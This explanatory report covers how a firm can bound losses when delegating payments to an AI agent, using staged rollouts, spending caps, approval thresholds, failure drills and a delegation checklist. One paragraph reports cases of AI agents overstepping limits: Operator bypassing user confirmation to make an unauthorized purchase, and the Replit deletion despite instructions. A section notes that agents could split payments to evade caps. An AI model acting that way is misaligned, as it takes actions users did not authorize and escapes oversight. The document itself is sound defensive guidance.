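CrowdStrike's security software runs so deep inside Windows that a fault in it can crash the whole computer. The company released new versions of the software in stages, first to its own machines and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it also sent out detection updates that skipped these stages. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released a faulty detection update at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then, it had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to an estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

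The fault had escaped several rounds of testing. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update required the software to read 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. The tests and the four earlier updates of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. The July update was the first to look for a specific value there. The earlier updates had worked, but they provided no evidence about what would happen when the software tried to read the 21st input.

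Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* describes how some administrators had to visit thousands of machines, which could take days. By July 29, the number of Windows computers online with CrowdStrike's software was back to about 99% of its level before the update. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the 8.5 million affected devices and waited for the results, the update would have crashed only about 85,000 devices.

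CrowdStrike concluded that it should have staged updates of this kind. It now sends each one to a small test group, then to successively larger groups, and waits for results before each expansion. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can keep a particular version or schedule later updates for critical machines. The software can also detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode, which should make a future fault easier to reverse. These are the company's own descriptions, so they are weaker evidence than an independent test.

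### Staging a new version of the payments agent

The payments firm can start a new version of its agent on 1% of payments, or about $13,700 a day. If the new version misdirects all of those payments and staff take three days to notice, the firm loses about $41,000. At 12% of payments, the same fault would cost about $493,000. The firm should not raise the share above 12% until the new version has run at that level for three days without a problem.

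A fault that affects only some payments can get through the early stages. In three days at 1%, the new version makes about 82 payments. If it gets 1 payment in 100 wrong, there is a 44% chance that all 82 are right. In three days at 12%, it makes nearly 1,000 payments, and at least one would almost certainly be wrong, though the staff would still have to notice it.

The early stages of a rollout also have to include the kinds of payment that might go wrong. Knight installed its new code over several days, but the trading program that used it didn't begin until August 1, so the earlier stages could not reveal the fault. If the payments firm finishes its rollout before the end of the month, it may miss a fault that only affects month-end invoices.

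### What the product now describes

The first version of the firm's risk table had three kinds of year. Now suppose the agent can spend only $500,000 between reviews, and the clerk checks 29 payments at each review. If the outdated bank details affect 1 payment in 100, the losses change as follows.

| Kind of year | Probability | Loss without limits | Loss with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated slips only | 0.90 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
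| Outdated bank details for one group of suppliers | 0.08 | $200,000 | About $20,000 |
| Faulty update | 0.02 | $1,250,000 | About $500,000 |
| Average over all years | | $50,000 | About $20,600 |

The expected number of wrong payments falls from 100 to about 41, and multiplying that number by $500 gives the same $20,600, or 2 cents per payment. This product previously left out a 2% chance of failure, but if the limits work, the firm can survive the worst year listed, and the product describes the agent's ordinary cost.

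The firm's risk of failing now depends mostly on whether the limits work, which is much easier to test than how often the agent makes ruinous errors. The firm can simulate a fault on a test copy of the system and see whether payments stop. By the rule of three, 60 drills without a failure support a failure rate of at most 5% for the stop. If a ruinous update has a 2% chance of happening each year and the stop fails 5% of the time, the firm has a 0.1% chance of failing each year. If such an update came once in five years, the annual chance would be 1%.

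This calculation assumes that the update doesn't also disable the stop, which is a good reason to let the bank enforce it. The drills should include faults in the model, the supplier register and the software that counts payments. Trout and colleagues recommend that, where applicable, insurers conduct or require "chaos testing", in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds.

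The firm would need about 1,000 reviews a year, with 29 checks in each. At five minutes per check and $40 an hour, the reviews would cost about $97,000 a year but reduce the expected loss by only $29,400. They are worth the money if the firm would lose more than about $3.5 million in future profits by failing. A firm with less to lose could automate some of the checks or accept more risk.

### Small payments and tired approvers

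An agent or an attacker can get around a $10,000 cap by splitting a $30,000 payment into four. The firm can make this harder by capping the weekly total paid to any one bank account, with a lower cap for accounts whose details have recently changed. An attacker could still use many accounts, so the firm also needs the overall limit and the random checks.

Asking a person to approve more payments can make approval less effective. In the heavy-tailed example, lowering the approval threshold from $10,000 to $1,000 raises the clerk's work from 7 payments a day to 91. Suppose the clerk catches 95% of errors when checking 7 payments a day but 60% when checking 91. The $10,000 threshold then prevents about $27,700 of expected losses a year, compared with $22,000 for the $1,000 threshold. The lower threshold would be better only if the clerk caught more than three-quarters of errors when checking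 91 payments a day. These catch rates are assumptions, but the firm can measure its own by adding deliberately wrong payments to the queue and blocking any that the clerk approves.

Some AI agents, including Claude Code, already ask for approval, but this safeguard can fail even when the user is paying attention. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator bypassed user confirmation and made an unauthorized purchase. Instructions can fail too, as in the Replit deletion. The firm should therefore enforce approval through the agent's permissions. If the agent can only propose a change to a supplier's bank details, and a separate system applies it after a clerk agrees, the agent can't skip the clerk by ignoring an instruction.

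### When a backup or a money limit doesn't help

A backup that shares the fault can make things worse, as Knight found when it returned to its old code. Switching to another AI model may not help if both models read the same corrupted supplier register. When nobody understands a fault, the safest response is usually to stop the agent's payments and have clerks make the urgent ones. The firm should work out in advance how many payments the clerks can handle. If ten clerks can each make 200 a day, they can do nearly three-quarters of the agent's usual work.

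A spending limit restricts only the harm an agent can do by making payments. To limit the harm from a leak of confidential information, the firm can restrict how many records the agent can read, for example by giving it access only to the records of suppliers with a payment due that day. If an agent controls machinery, the machinery needs physical limits on its speed or force, because compensation doesn't undo an injury.

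Even a limit set in the right unit can misstate the harm. CrowdStrike's faulty update affected less than 1% of Windows machines, but Microsoft attributed its broad effects to the many critical services that use CrowdStrike's software. An update released first to 1% of computers could still shut down a hospital if the hospital's computers are in that 1%.

### A checklist for delegation

A reviewer can work through these steps in order.

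1. Decide whose losses count, and how large a loss each of them can survive. Subtract ordinary losses and divide the rest by the number of serious faults to allow for in a year. This gives the budget for one fault.
2. List everything the agent's permissions allow it to do, including actions it has no reason to take. Remove any permission it doesn't need.
3. Look for harms that money can't repair, such as injuries and disclosed secrets. If one of these would be unacceptable and no limit on access or physical force can prevent it, refuse that part of the delegation.
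4. Multiply the most the agent can lose in an hour by the hours staff would need to notice and stop it, including nights and weekends. Use a measured time from a drill.
5. If the result is within the budget, calculate the expected loss from error rates and average losses in each stake band. Accept the delegation if its benefits are greater than this loss and the cost of supervision.
6. If the result is over the budget, add a cap on each action, a cap on the total between reviews or a holding period. Release new versions in stages. Repeat step 4 until the result is within the budget.
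7. Try to break each limit. Split a large payment into small ones, add wrong payments to the approval queue, and simulate a fault that affects the agent and its backup together.
8. Add the cost of reviews and delayed payments, then compare the limited agent with the current arrangement under the same rule. Accept it with those limits if it does better, and refuse it if it does worse or if the limits failed their tests.
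9. Repeat the review whenever the model, its permissions, the payment volume or the bank's procedures change.
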